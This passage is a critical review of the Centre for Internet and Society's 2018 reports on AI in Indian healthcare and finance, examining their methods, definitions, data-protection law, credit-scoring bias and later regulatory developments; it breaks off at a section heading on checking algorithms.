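# The Centre for Internet and Society's 2018 case studies of artificial intelligence in India

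## How the reports were made and the law they examined

In 2018 the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research organisation in India, published a series of sector-by-sector reports on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the country. CIS had operated since 2008, according to its *CIS Annual Report* for 2013–14, and had offices in Bangalore and Delhi. CIS says it works on policy concerning privacy, freedom of expression, accessibility for people with disabilities, intellectual property, and openness, including open data and open-source software.

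The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) collected the reports on a web page titled *Artificial Intelligence in India: A Compendium*. The page lists four sectors: healthcare, manufacturing, governance and finance. CIS set the same questions for each. The researchers asked how the sector was using AI at the time, how people there talked about it, and who was developing, deploying and regulating it. They also asked what effects AI was already having, what effects might follow, and what difficulties policymakers faced in regulating it.

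### Dates, drafts and funding

The healthcare report, *Artificial Intelligence in the Healthcare Industry in India* by Paul, Hickok and colleagues, came first. It is undated, but it cites an interview of 16 January 2018, and a footnote in the finance report gives the healthcare report's publication date as 26 January. The Tech Panda's *CIS Predicts High Investment in Indian AI Healthcare* also places it in January.

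*AI in Banking and Finance*, by Goudarzi, Hickok and Sinha, covers only what they had found by 10 May 2018. On 19 June, CIS added a note to the compendium page to explain that it had removed the report's interview quotes because they were still "in the process of being confirmed". It must therefore have posted a first version within the six weeks after 10 May. The link now leads to the edited draft, which still lists interviews among its inputs, but readers cannot easily tell which statements are based on them.

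Basu and Hickok's *Artificial Intelligence in the Governance Sector in India* was published on the CIS website on 14 September 2018. The governance and finance reports are labelled "working draft" on their pages. The healthcare report has no such label on its cover, but on the compendium page CIS calls all the reports drafts and asks for comments. Citations should give the version as well as the title, especially for the finance report.

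Google India paid for the research, as the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) discloses on the same page. Google is also one of the companies the research covers, so it matters how the researchers treat it. Paul and colleagues describe Google's eye-screening work with an Indian hospital group favourably, relying on a magazine article. They also report criticism of the work that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory in London, did with the Royal Free Hospital. Critics said that people had not been properly told what data would go to Google. These two passages are not enough to show whether the funder had influence, and the funding alone is not evidence of bias. CIS lists Google India again among its donors for 2019–20, along with Facebook India, the Mozilla Foundation and Privacy International. CIS also belonged to the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies and civil society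 groups, according to *AI in India*, a policy brief drawn from the case studies (Sinha, Hickok and Basu, 2018).

### How CIS gathered its evidence

The work began with *Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2017 literature review by Anand that covered academic articles, policy papers and news from several countries on the history, definition, effects and regulation of AI. The Centre for Internet and Society presented the review as the first in a series that would later map particular sectors.

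For each sector, the researchers then searched for AI products by keyword. In healthcare they paired technical terms (machine learning, neural networks, multi-agent systems, fuzzy logic) with sector terms such as diagnostics, telemedicine and health insurance. The technical terms also included "innovation in healthcare", which is not specific to AI. The finance list included "chatbots", "robo-banking" and "natural language processing", along with "fintech", "wallets" and "payments", but not credit scoring or fraud detection. Goudarzi and colleagues found that language technologies, especially chatbots, dominated the sector. They may well have been right, but searching for chatbots made finding them more likely, and the draft offers no check on how far the search terms produced the result.

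CIS next did what it called ecosystem mapping, sorting the organisations it had found into developers, users, funders, government bodies, and research or industry bodies, and listing them in an annex. The material came from company websites, newspapers, industry reports and academic papers, supplemented by interviews and roundtables. Basu and Hickok list press releases, media briefings and newspaper articles as their sources for the governance mapping, and say they hope to add first-hand information later. None of the methods described in the reports involved testing a system or auditing its results.

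Paul and colleagues divided the healthcare products by function into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive tools. Descriptive tools find patterns in past events, predictive tools estimate what will happen, and prescriptive tools suggest treatments. The scheme came from a single interview, on 24 November 2017, with a Dr A. Agrawal. This is probably the Anurag Agrawal whom Paul and colleagues list elsewhere as a principal scientist at a government genomics institute and a member of the government's AI Task Force. At least eight footnotes cite the interview, some of them for broad claims, such as that descriptive AI was the most widely used kind in healthcare, which therefore rest on one informed scientist's opinion rather than a survey.

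Alongside the desk research, CIS held roundtables on healthcare (30 November 2017), manufacturing and services (19 January 2018), finance (7 February 2018) and governance (16 March 2018). CIS staff presented provisional findings, and participants responded. Mohandas's *AI and Healthcare in India* records practitioners, startups and think tanks at the healthcare meeting but mentions no patients. CIS's *AI and Manufacturing and Services in India* records multinational companies, academics and practitioners at the manufacturing meeting.

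A remark made at one of these meetings could later appear in a report as fact. Mohandas records what participants said about Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment adviser. They said that patients were fully aware of the process and gave express consent, and that staff took care to keep their data anonymous. Paul and colleagues repeat all of this in nearly the same words as a fact about one Indian hospital group, without a footnote or any sign that it came from a meeting attended by people who used such tools. The claims may be true, but the evidence for them is the word of people with an interest in the matter.

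The same caution applies to the reports' totals for developers, hospitals and financial institutions, which are a poor measure of adoption. A count of announcements gives a pilot in one ward the same weight as a system in daily use across a hospital chain. It also includes products that their makers have dropped, as long as the press releases are still online. In finance, undercounting is probably the larger problem. Banks advertise chatbots because they want customers to use them, but they have little reason to publicise a model used to decide who gets a loan. Goudarzi and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the use of AI in financial decisions "arguably more significant" than chatbots and "less documented". Neither they nor Paul and colleagues claim that their lists are complete. The lists do establish that, by a certain date, a named company was offering, or a named institution had announced,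 something it called AI.

### The working definition of AI

CIS chose a loose definition of AI. Anand had found no agreement in the literature on how to define it. One scholar she cites lists five ways (by structure, behaviour, capability, function or principle), and another writer observes that once a machine masters a task, people stop regarding the task as a sign of intelligence. Paul and colleagues therefore defined AI as "a dynamic learning system that can be used in decision making and ...", and Goudarzi and colleagues adopted the same wording.

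Read strictly, the phrase would exclude systems that follow fixed rules, since they don't learn. In practice the researchers applied it much more broadly. Among the uses of AI in Indian hospitals, Paul and colleagues mention private chains that had bought Microsoft products, including Office 365. They also mention the implantable defibrillator, which monitors the heartbeat and gives a shock when the rhythm goes wrong. Surgeons have implanted defibrillators since 1980, and conventional ones work by preset thresholds.

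Participants at the roundtables had noticed how difficult it was to decide what counts as AI. *AI in Banking and Finance*, Mohandas's event report of the February meeting, describes a long discussion of whether chatbots qualify. The group reasoned that a chatbot that only picks from pre-installed replies is automation, and that it has to process data and learn from it to count as AI. The Centre for Internet and Society reports that one participant at the governance roundtable doubted whether the scoring models used in securities trading were AI "in the truest sense", because they mainly performed statistical analysis. Others wanted agreement on the difference between algorithms, machine learning, automation and AI before anybody drafted rules.

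Basu and Hickok responded with a narrower test. For them, AI "replaces the brain whereas automation replaces the muscles", and a tool that makes a repetitive decision counts as automation. This creates a new difficulty, because most machine-learning systems, such as spam filters, make one kind of decision repeatedly. It also means that the sector reports differ in what they count as AI. Goudarzi and colleagues include a bank's "software robotics" for sorting email and entering data, which would not count as AI under Basu and Hickok's governance test.

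No definition could have fully solved the problem with the evidence CIS had, because whether a product learns depends on how it works internally. Goudarzi and colleagues acknowledge that public information did not always show what type of AI a company was using. When it did not, they relied on the vendor's own label.

### The law in 2018

India had no statute on AI. Goudarzi and colleagues also found no overarching policy or governance structure for it, only older laws that applied to it. The only one that applied to all the private companies in the reports was Section 43A of the Information Technology Act, 2000, with the rules the government issued under it in 2011. Section 43A makes a company liable for compensation if its negligence in securing sensitive personal data causes someone a loss. Under the rules, such data includes medical records and financial details such as bank account and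 card data.

Under the rules, a company must get written consent before it collects such data, and tell the person why it is collecting the data and who will receive it. If it passes the data on, it must make sure the recipient has adequate security. It must also publish a privacy policy, appoint a grievance officer, let people correct or withdraw their data, and follow reasonable security practices. The international standard ISO 27001 is an accepted benchmark for those practices.

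On paper that is a fair amount of protection, and participants at the healthcare roundtable pointed out that a legal framework did exist. Paul and colleagues reply that compliance was minimal because nobody enforced the rules. They give no source for this, though it is plausible. They also say the government may have exceeded its powers by issuing rules on consent and privacy under a section of the Act that deals with data security.

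AI also created a problem that better enforcement of the rules would not have solved. The list of protected financial data is short, and a lender's model can infer equally revealing information from data that is not on it, such as location or patterns of behaviour. Goudarzi and colleagues wanted the definition of financial information revisited for this reason. They also wanted provisions on automated decisions and anonymisation.

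Two developments in 2017 promised broader privacy protection. In *Puttaswamy*, decided on 24 August 2017, nine judges of the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Indian constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. The state may intrude on it only with a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. The judgment gave citizens a direct argument against government systems but left private companies largely to legislation. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology also asked a committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, to propose a data protection law. Paul and colleagues write that the ministry set up the committee because of the judgment, but in a footnote they date the committee to 31 July 2017, more than three weeks before the court ruled.

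The committee published a white paper in November 2017. Goudarzi and colleagues report that it treated AI as part of a "Big Data ecosystem" that needed regulation, and favoured a law covering both manual and automated processing. The committee's final report and draft bill came out in July 2018, too late for the healthcare and finance reports but before the governance report.

The government was developing AI policy separately, with economic growth as its main concern. In 2017 the Ministry of Commerce and Industry set up an Artificial Intelligence Task Force of academics, researchers and industry leaders, with officials from bodies including the defence research organisation and the agency that runs Aadhaar, the national identity system. Its report appeared on 21 March 2018, according to *The AI Task Force Report*, CIS's published response (Hickok, Mohandas and Barooah, 2018). The task force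 identified ten domains in which AI could help India's development, including financial technology, and recommended an ombudsman, data banks and exchanges, and six centres of excellence for research. A commentator for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), who sat on a separate defence ministry task force, thought the research centres were the most practical of these ideas and the treatment of national security was "perfunctory". The planning body NITI Aayog published a second government roadmap later in 2018. Neither document created legal duties for anyone using AI.

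### What the DPDP Act changed

Parliament passed the comprehensive law five years later, as the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (DPDP Act). It covers all digital personal data and drops the separate category of sensitive data, so a lender can no longer avoid the law by using data that isn't listed as sensitive. Unlike Section 43A, it also applies to government bodies, although the central government can exempt agencies on grounds such as security and public order. Organisations must give notice, obtain specific and informed consent unless the Act permits the use without it, protect the data, and report breaches to both a new Data Protection Board and the people affected. Penalties can reach 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees.

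That money goes to the state. The Act repeals Section 43A, which let people seek compensation from a company that had failed to protect their data. It also does not give anyone a right to an explanation of an automated decision. The closest provision is in the 2025 rules, which require "significant data fiduciaries", the large or high-risk data handlers that the government designates, to check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights.

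Most of this has yet to take effect, because the government set a staggered timetable when it notified the rules in November 2025. The provisions creating the Board took effect at once. Those on consent managers, the registered intermediaries through which people can give and withdraw consent, were due to follow in November 2026. The main duties on notice, consent, security and breach reporting are due to begin in May 2027, when the repeal of Section 43A also takes effect. Until then, Indian hospitals and lenders using AI remain subject to the 2011 rules.

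## Healthcare: diagnosis tools, patient data and missing certification

Under their three-way scheme, Paul and colleagues classed Niramai, a startup that looks for early breast cancer in heat images of the chest, as descriptive, and Artelus, which aimed to screen patients in rural areas short of doctors, as predictive. They classed Qure.ai as prescriptive because it recommended treatment plans as well as reading scans.

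The Centre for Internet and Society did not apply the labels "descriptive", "predictive" and "prescriptive" consistently. It classes IBM's Watson for Oncology as prescriptive in its list of developers but predictive in its list of hospitals, and Google's eye-screening software as prescriptive in the first list but descriptive in the second. It also classes an insurer's customer-service chatbot as predictive. This inconsistency weakens its claim that descriptive AI was the most widely used kind. Its annex lists 29 developers as predictive, nine as descriptive and six as prescriptive, while ten hospitals are descriptive and four predictive. These counts support the claim for hospitals but not for developers, and both counts are unreliable because the labels are inconsistent.

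### What the mapping counted

Paul and colleagues identified 14 hospitals using AI, 17 research and industry bodies, 17 government bodies and 30 funders. Some had little to do with AI. The list includes the H. N. Reliance Foundation Hospital because patients could book appointments and see their records online, and Tata Memorial Hospital because it supplied data to startups, with its ethics committee's approval. The government bodies include the National eHealth Authority, which was still only a proposal, and the space agency ISRO, which "could potentially" develop standards. Six funders are included only for their investments in 1MG and NetMeds, two online pharmacies that do not appear among the developers.

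Paul and colleagues count 36 Indian developers and eight foreign ones, which matches the 44 entries in the annex. A few lines later they refer to "fifty four" companies, which must be a slip, so 44 is the figure to cite. Their breakdown by field covers only 41 companies: 17 in diagnostics, 19 in telemedicine, four in drug discovery and pharmaceuticals, and one in medical equipment. The missing three appear to be Netripples, which sells software to hospitals, and the insurers Bajaj Allianz and ICICI Lombard, since none of the four fields covers hospitals or insurance. At least one of the 44, the appointment-booking service Practo, was still planning to add AI to its platform.

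### Watson, retinal screening and Wysa

Watson for Oncology analysed a patient's records together with the medical literature and suggested treatments to the doctor. Manipal Hospitals, a private chain, used it for seven types of cancer. Paul and colleagues report that the chain's facilities provided cancer care to more than 200,000 patients a year. That figure comes from Manipal's own material and does not show how many of these patients had a doctor who consulted Watson.

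Paul and colleagues then report two criticisms from the American press. One was that Watson was a "mechanical turk", a machine with people hidden inside, because a small panel of cancer experts had written its recommendations. According to the same article, IBM had never allowed an independent study of the product, and nobody had followed up to see whether its advice helped patients. The other came from doctors outside the United States, who complained that Watson favoured American patients and standards of care. Paul and colleagues do not discuss what either criticism meant for Manipal. Watson may not have met their definition of AI as a system that learns if the panel wrote its recommendations. Indian patients were also among those it served worst, if the foreign doctors were right.

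IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to an investment firm, Francisco Partners, in 2022. A later CIS study, *AI for Healthcare* (Sengupta, Mohandas and colleagues, 2024), gives Manipal as an example of a hospital chain using AI and cites a product for radiology reports.

Google's project with Aravind, a chain of eye hospitals, had the narrower aim of detecting retinal damage caused by diabetes. The damage can eventually cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the damage early. Aravind supplied retinal images, and Google used them to train the software. Paul and colleagues write that clinical trials had succeeded and that Aravind was trying to use the software routinely. They also name other eye hospitals as users of Google's software, but not reliably, because they describe the L V Prasad Eye Institute as Google's partner in the text and as Microsoft's in the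 annex. In February 2019, Google and its sister company Verily announced that Aravind's hospital in Madurai had begun using the software in its clinic.

Wysa was a mental-health chatbot made by the Indian company Touchkin. Users typed about their troubles and received supportive replies, and the service could pass some cases to a human. At the November 2017 roundtable, participants said people confided in such chatbots because they did not have to sign up or give a name. According to Mohandas, one participant described a case where a chatbot kept someone from self-harm.

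Paul and colleagues give two accounts of Wysa's data that are not easy to reconcile. They write, based on the company's website, that Wysa used a phone's sensors to track changes in communication, activity and sleep, and warned users who might be at risk of depression. But they also write, based on an interview with the company, that all interactions were anonymous, that Wysa did not need a name, age or location, and that it did not attach sensor data to anything that could identify the user.

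Both accounts could be accurate, but the second does not establish anonymity. To notice that someone is sleeping less than last month, a service has to recognise the same person or phone over time. A long record of one person's sleep, movement and communication may also be distinctive enough to identify them when combined with other data. Paul and colleagues cite research elsewhere on re-identifying supposedly anonymous records, but they do not apply it to Wysa or mention any technical check of the company's claim. In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Wysa a "breakthrough device" designation, which speeds up the review of a product but does not approve it.

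Paul and colleagues concluded from products like these that AI "appears to be addressing issues of economic disparity" rather than widening the gap, as some had feared. They reasoned that most Indian initiatives aimed to reach rural and poor patients. Their only citation is a July 2017 article in the *Economic Times* about technology in rural healthcare. They had mostly reviewed companies' descriptions of whom they hoped to serve, which are weak evidence of who was benefiting. Many of the hospitals on their list were private.

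Later sources give reasons to doubt the 2018 claim. Haider (2020), in *Barriers to the adoption of Artificial Intelligence in healthcare in India*, cites warnings that people with smartphones and 4G connections would benefit first, and that women in South Asia were less likely than men to own a phone. A doctor studying AI in critical care told Sengupta and colleagues in 2024 that the doctor's own hospital setting used no AI tools, and that only private practice was applying AI. The 2018 claim was premature, although this evidence does not prove that AI widened the gap.

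### Patient data

India had a lot of health data in 2018, but little of it was in a form developers could use. Under the Electronic Health Record Standards that the health ministry issued in 2016, patients own their records, can see them at any time, and must consent before a hospital discloses them for purposes outside routine care. Hospitals must encrypt records and log changes, but they may share data freely once they have removed personal identifiers.

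Hospitals interpreted the standards differently. Some thought that photographing a doctor's handwritten notes counted as digitising them, and hospitals kept records for different lengths of time. Sengupta and colleagues cite a January 2022 press report that 60–70% of mid-sized and large hospitals still lacked adequate systems for collecting and storing digital records.

Open data was also scarce. Most of the health data on the government's public portal came from a single information system, and researchers had questioned its accuracy. The data covered the public sector, although private providers delivered almost 70% of healthcare. It also consisted of totals, which cannot be used to train a diagnostic model. Startups therefore turned to public datasets from the United States and Europe. Paul and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of the prostate-specific antigen test, a blood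 test for prostate cancer. They write that the thresholds doctors use for American patients would not suit Indian ones, and that a model trained on American patients would likewise have to be retrained.

To show what India lacked, Paul and colleagues point to countries that shared more data, but they misattribute one example. They credit the "UK NIH Clinical Centre" with releasing over 100,000 anonymised chest X-rays from more than 30,000 patients. The NIH is the US National Institutes of Health, and their own footnote links to its website. They seem to have confused it with Britain's National Health Service, which they discuss in the previous sentence. The annex contains a similar error. Its link for a "National Cancer Research Institute" that supposedly holds data on Indian patients leads to the US government's cancer site. The X-ray release still supports the argument that other countries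 shared more data, but it is not evidence of British policy.

Weak regulation let startups in India get large amounts of health data more easily than they could have in countries with strict privacy laws. India had no formal regime for anonymisation, and nobody was effectively enforcing the 2011 rules on sensitive data. Some startups anonymised the data they received, but they did so voluntarily and to their own standards. Paul and colleagues call the situation a "double edged sword", mainly because startups could not predict what future rules would require.

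A more immediate risk to patients was the theft of their records. In 2016 hackers broke into the database of a diagnostic laboratory in Mumbai, and the medical records of more than 35,000 people leaked, including HIV test results. Hackers had attacked the database repeatedly in the preceding months, sometimes three times a week, but the laboratory had done nothing to secure it. Many of the patients may never have found out about the leak. The breach did not involve AI, but startups that collect medical records to train models create more copies that could be stolen.

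Paul and colleagues want both more open data and stronger privacy. They suggest a public body that would collect hospital records, remove identifying details and release the results to developers. The proposal depends on how well that body removes the details, because it cannot recall a dataset once others have downloaded it. They note that government plans for health data contain little on standards for this, but they propose none themselves. They also suggest a data sandbox, where companies would work on anonymised records under controlled conditions. This carries less risk because the records need not leave the sandbox.

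The health ministry was also drafting a separate law on health data, but the researchers could not obtain the draft. The law never passed, and the DPDP Act will apply to hospitals instead.

### Consent, liability and medical devices

In 2018 the Medical Council of India regulated doctors under a 2002 code of ethics, which requires them to keep patients' information confidential and obtain informed consent before a procedure. Paul and colleagues cite nothing in it that obliges a doctor to tell a patient that software contributed to a diagnosis. The 2011 rules required consent for collecting the patient's data, which is separate from consent to the use of software in a diagnosis.

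Even formal consent might not mean much. In *Samira Kohli v. Dr. Prabha Manchanda* (2008), the Supreme Court observed that many poor patients have no ready access to care and so accept whatever treatment a doctor offers. Paul and colleagues add that illiteracy and deference to doctors make refusing even harder. This casts doubt on the assurance, which they repeat elsewhere, that Manipal's patients were fully aware of how Watson worked.

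Indian law allows patients to bring civil and criminal cases against medical professionals for negligence, and participants at the roundtable said that nobody else involved was being held responsible. A doctor could be liable for a wrong treatment even if a software fault or a data-entry mistake had caused it. Some participants thought the law should also hold the software's creator liable. Paul and colleagues agree that there is a gap, but they recommend only that policymakers address it by understanding cost, quality of care and insurability. They do not propose how to divide responsibility between a doctor who accepts bad advice and the company that supplied it.

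The Medical Devices Rules of 2017 offered a way to check products before they reached a doctor. The rules sort devices into four classes by risk. Manufacturers of Class A devices, which carry the lowest risk, need no audit before getting a licence. Class B requires a third-party audit, and Classes C and D require an official inspection. Before these rules, according to Mohandas, the Drug Controller regulated only 15 kinds of device. She expected that from January 2018 the new rules would cover almost every device sold in India.

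In 2020 the government extended its medical device rules to a much wider range of products, including software intended for diagnosing disease or monitoring patients. Licences became compulsory for the two lower-risk classes of device in October 2022 and for the two higher-risk classes a year later. In November 2024, Sengupta and colleagues still considered it unclear whether the definition of a medical device covered every kind of medical AI. The drug regulator published draft guidance on medical device software, including software that uses AI, in October 2025.

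### Are clinical trials the wrong test?

Startups at the roundtable complained that doctors and hospitals kept asking them for proof of a clinical trial. They said trials were expensive and slow, and that no regulation explained how to run one for software. Unlike a drug, software changes during testing, so a product could be obsolete by the time anyone approved it. Paul and colleagues agree, calling trials "inappropriate forms of certification" for medical devices and digital health platforms.

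The startups were right that a trial of one version of a model is weaker evidence about the next version, especially if the company has retrained it on new data. But this is a reason to test again after each important change, not to skip the first test. A company can also gather some clinical evidence relatively quickly by running its software on scans from patients whose condition specialists have already established, and counting the cases it misses and the healthy people it flags. Such a study cannot show that patients end up healthier, and a product that recommends treatments needs evidence of that too.

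Hospitals also had good reasons to ask, because their doctors would be blamed for mistakes and many of the products had been trained on data from foreign patients. According to Paul and colleagues, Watson was sold around the world without an independent study. Participants at the roundtable recalled that the Aadhaar identity system had looked efficient in tests on a small population and showed its faults only when the whole country used it.

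Haider repeats the startups' complaint but also cites Pinninti and Rajappa (2020), who argue that AI should need approval based on trials and better patient outcomes. The startups that Sengupta and colleagues interviewed in 2024 said doctors became willing to use their products only after seeing convincing clinical results. If so, clinical evidence helps companies sell their products as well as protecting patients.

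Paul and colleagues describe a middle course, the FDA's December 2017 guidance on medical software, which set different evidence requirements for different categories of software. Indian officials could have built something similar on the risk classes in the country's device rules. They could then have required very little evidence for a pill reminder and a great deal for a system that recommends chemotherapy. Paul and colleagues ask for "an appropriate certification system" but do not specify what a company would have to prove to pass.

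### The recommendations

Paul and colleagues' most ambitious proposal was a national agency to oversee AI and make systems transparent and accountable without stifling innovation. Roundtable participants had been less sure that one agency could do the job. They considered the Medical Council, the Drug Controller and a new body, and one suggestion was for the Medical Council to handle medical questions and a future data regulator to handle data. India has come closer to this divided model. A National Medical Commission has replaced the Medical Council, the drug regulator licenses devices, and the DPDP Act creates a board for data, but no agency oversees medical AI as a whole.

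The idea of a regulatory sandbox also came from the roundtable, where participants cited Japan's sandboxes for health and self-driving vehicles. Mohandas describes a sandbox as a way to relax rules so that a company can launch its product, while Paul and colleagues describe it as a way to test the product thoroughly before launch. Under Mohandas's version, patients may be using a product that has met a lower standard. Neither Mohandas nor Paul and colleagues specify which rules the government would relax, or who would compensate a patient harmed during the trial.

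Other, more modest recommendations were design standards, ethics committees inside organisations, AI courses in medical colleges, consistent use of the record standards, and a comprehensive privacy law. In 2023 the Indian Council of Medical Research, a government body, published non-binding ethical guidelines for medical AI. They contain ten principles and give hospital ethics committees a role in reviewing proposals.

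### Who used the report, and what CIS did next

The technology site The Tech Panda covered the report under a headline about high investment. Paul and colleagues had written only that investment appeared to be growing, and later in the report they called it limited.

Haider relied on the report far more heavily, citing Paul and colleagues on nearly every topic from infrastructure to liability. She wrote her review in five and a half days of desk work for K4D, a research service funded by the British government's development department. The review made some thin evidence look more solid. It states that descriptive AI is "currently the most widely used" kind, but that claim rests on one interview from more than two years earlier. On liability and on doctors helping startups to run trials, Haider cites Paul and colleagues and Mohandas as if they were separate sources, but Paul and colleagues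 had taken both points from Mohandas's account of the roundtable.

CIS published a much larger study of the subject in November 2024, with support from the Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab. Between January and April 2024, a survey agency questioned 500 people online: 150 medical professionals, 175 people from healthcare institutions and 175 from technology companies. The CIS team also interviewed 18 people. Asking people what they did was a clear improvement on counting press releases. But the agency chose respondents who already knew about AI in healthcare, so the percentages do not describe Indian hospitals or doctors in general. The answers were also self-reported, and the team tried but failed to engage patient advocacy groups.

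Some of the 2018 problems remained. About 44% of medical professionals, and the same share of respondents from healthcare institutions, said they used open data from places such as the United States and Europe. Most respondents from institutions (86%) and technology companies (78%) said they anonymised personal information, though the survey could not test how well they did so. Among the institutions, 74% obtained AI systems from outside vendors and 11% used systems built in-house. Only 26% of respondents from technology companies worked with doctors when developing and deploying AI.

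## Banking and finance: chatbots, credit decisions and liability

Goudarzi and colleagues found 53 companies that had developed AI products for banks and other financial firms, 41 of them Indian and 12 foreign. Nineteen made tools for dealing with customers, such as chatbots and virtual assistants, and eight automated back-office work such as checking credentials. Only five worked on credit scoring and three on fraud detection. (The main text gives four for credit scoring, but the categories add up to 53 only with the annex's five.)

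The banking and finance case study also lists 24 institutions as using AI. The State Bank of India was testing an assistant called SIA, ICICI Bank had a chatbot called iPal, and Canara Bank had a humanoid robot called Mitra. As in healthcare, some entries are weak. The list includes the Royal Bank of Scotland's chatbot Luvo and JPMorgan Chase's contract-reading software COIN, which those banks had introduced abroad. Microsec Finance is listed as using a chatbot, but the article cited for it has a headline about fashion retailers.

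Goudarzi and colleagues describe adoption as rising steeply but still in its infancy. Both can be true, since adoption can grow quickly from a small base. But their evidence for the rise is that worldwide investment in AI grew from $4.0 billion in 2015 to $5.1 billion, which doesn't show how quickly Indian banks were adopting it.

The case studies' other judgment has better support. They describe banks running trials with startups, and seven years later most lenders in a Reserve Bank of India survey still had no AI. The survey appears in the *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), which a committee of academics, officials and executives wrote for the central bank. Of the 612 banks and other financial institutions surveyed between February and May 2025, only 127 (21%) were using or developing AI, and most of those relied on fairly simple models. Large banks were well ahead of small ones, so the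 share of customers whose bank uses AI is probably much higher than 21%.

### Chatbots and credit decisions

CIS thought from the start that chatbots were not the most important use of AI in finance. The invitation to the February 2018 meeting, *Roundtable on AI and Finance in India* (Goudarzi, 2018), called decisions made "behind the scenes" on creditworthiness, fraud and investments more significant. This judgment therefore did not come from the mapping. It is based on the stakes for customers, since a bad credit model can keep a business from opening, while a bad chatbot wastes someone's time.

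Customers may also have used chatbots less than the publicity suggested. According to Mohandas, people at the meeting said customers were reluctant to use them and preferred to talk to a person about money. Many could not phrase a question in a way the software understood, and developers had trained most of it on English.

The 2018 search may have undercounted AI tools for lending. The CIS annex lists almost four times as many developers of customer tools as of credit-scoring tools. In the 2025 survey, institutions reported 583 AI applications in use or under development, of which 15.6% were for customer support and 13.7% for deciding whom to lend to. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because lending may have caught up since 2018.

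Several startups were already selling credit models in 2018. Capital Float and Monsoon CreditTech assessed small businesses, and Finomena worked in microfinance. Goudarzi and colleagues write that such models could draw on bank transactions, spending and earning habits, family history and mobile phone data. Accenture and Grameen Foundation India had developed an application that used video and audio to gauge microfinance clients' emotions.

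This data is attractive because many people have no borrowing record. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the Finance Sector in India* (Vipra, 2019), a study published by the Indian organisation IT for Change, cites an estimate that conventional scoring leaves out 90% of creditworthy people because it uses only loan repayments.

### A refused loan

Suppose a shopkeeper who has never borrowed from a bank applies for a loan through an app. The lender's model gives her a low score based on her phone's location, her calls and her spending, and the lender turns her down.

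According to Goudarzi and colleagues, India's credit information regulations of 2006 already required a notice giving the specific reasons for refusing credit. The notice had to include a copy of the applicant's credit report, the name and address of the credit information company that issued it, and any other information used in the decision. Credit information companies, also called credit bureaus, collect borrowing records from lenders.

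This worked reasonably well for an applicant with missed payments on file, who could read the report and dispute a mistake. It does much less for the shopkeeper, because her credit report may be empty and the lender may give "low score" as its reason. If the lender also sends her the other data it used, she might get months of location data and card payments without learning which counted against her. With some models, such as neural networks, the lender may not know which data lowered her score either.

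The definition of credit information in the 2005 Act had a similar limitation. Goudarzi and colleagues summarise it as covering the amount and nature of a person's loans, the security taken for them, and guarantees and similar facilities. All of these describe existing credit. The shopkeeper's calls and movements fall outside the definition even though the lender uses them for the same purpose, so any safeguard tied to the definition would not cover them. The researchers wanted the definition revisited.

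Goudarzi and colleagues also wanted applicants to have a clear right to an explanation and to a review by a human. The review is of little use without the explanation. If the shopkeeper learns that the model treated her frequent travel as a sign of instability, she can reply that she travels to buy stock. The reviewer then needs the same data and the authority to overturn the decision, because someone who sees only the score will probably confirm it. They do not say who would do the review or how soon.

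The committee that wrote for the Reserve Bank of India in 2025 noted that lenders already had to assess borrowers' economic profiles in a way that could be audited, and thought this rule could extend to AI. It also suggested amending existing rules so that lenders would tell borrowers when they use AI and let customers contest its decisions. These changes would not give applicants a right to an explanation, even where an auditor might be able to reconstruct the decision.

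### How old bias gets into a new model

Loan officers may have turned down most applicants from one district for years, regardless of their finances. If a developer trains a model to imitate those decisions, the model will learn to reject applicants from that district too. Training it to predict repayment instead only partly solves the problem, because the bank has no repayment records for people it refused. Deleting caste and religion from the data may not help much, since an address or a surname can be a proxy for either.

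Vipra describes how people who cannot get credit can become poorer, which leads the next model to rate them as worse risks. Vipra had found no systematic evidence of this cycle in India by 2019, but startups were already creating alternative credit scores for a large part of the population.

Goudarzi and colleagues state as fact that Indian banks were already "heavily biased" when deciding on loans. They cite no study for this, and their wording closely follows a remark that Mohandas recorded at the roundtable. The claim may well be true, but a reader who wants to cite it needs a better source.

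They also write, citing an earlier CIS study, that India had no non-discrimination provisions for the financial sector, including credit scoring. This is too strong, because the Reserve Bank told lenders in its 2003 fair practices code not to discriminate by sex, caste or religion. The narrower claim, that India had no such rule written for credit scoring, is easier to defend. The code was aimed at loan officers and gives banks no guidance on testing a model that uses an applicant's address, which can indicate her caste, even if caste itself is left out of the data.

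Roundtable participants proposed extending regulation to the data banks already held, as well as the data they would collect through AI. They also agreed that developers could build in safeguards against obvious bias, but that nobody had a reliable solution for less visible bias.

### Robo-advisers and payment data

Robo-advisers are automated services that recommend investments. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's securities regulator, proposed in a 2016 consultation paper to treat them as tools of a human adviser. Goudarzi and colleagues quote its proposal that the adviser "using the tool shall be held responsible for the advice". They contrast this with the United States, where robo-advisers register separately.

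Under SEBI's approach, an investor who loses money can pursue an identifiable person who already has a legal duty to act in the client's interest. The approach fits less well if no human adviser is involved. The researchers point out that SEBI seemed to have considered only software that assists a person.

Elsewhere, the same draft states that SEBI's guidelines make "the creator or employer" of an automated tool liable. This claim comes from Mohandas, whose footnote leads to the same consultation paper. The second account adds the software's developer to those liable and presents a proposal as if it were in force. The first account is safer to use because it quotes the consultation paper directly.

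According to Goudarzi and colleagues, the Reserve Bank's order of 6 April 2018 gave payment companies until 15 October 2018 to store all their payment data in India, because the bank wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to it. They warn that the order could raise costs for foreign firms, which might have to invest in Indian data centres, and could affect AI companies that depend on data.

Google funded the research and had an interest in this question because it ran a payment app in India, Tez, which the draft mentions. The researchers mostly discuss the order's costs, but they also note that the Srikrishna committee had considered local storage as a way to protect privacy. There is no sign that the funding shaped this passage.

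The order would have changed nothing for the shopkeeper, since a lender can feed data stored in Mumbai into a credit model as easily as data stored in Singapore.

### Checking the algorithms

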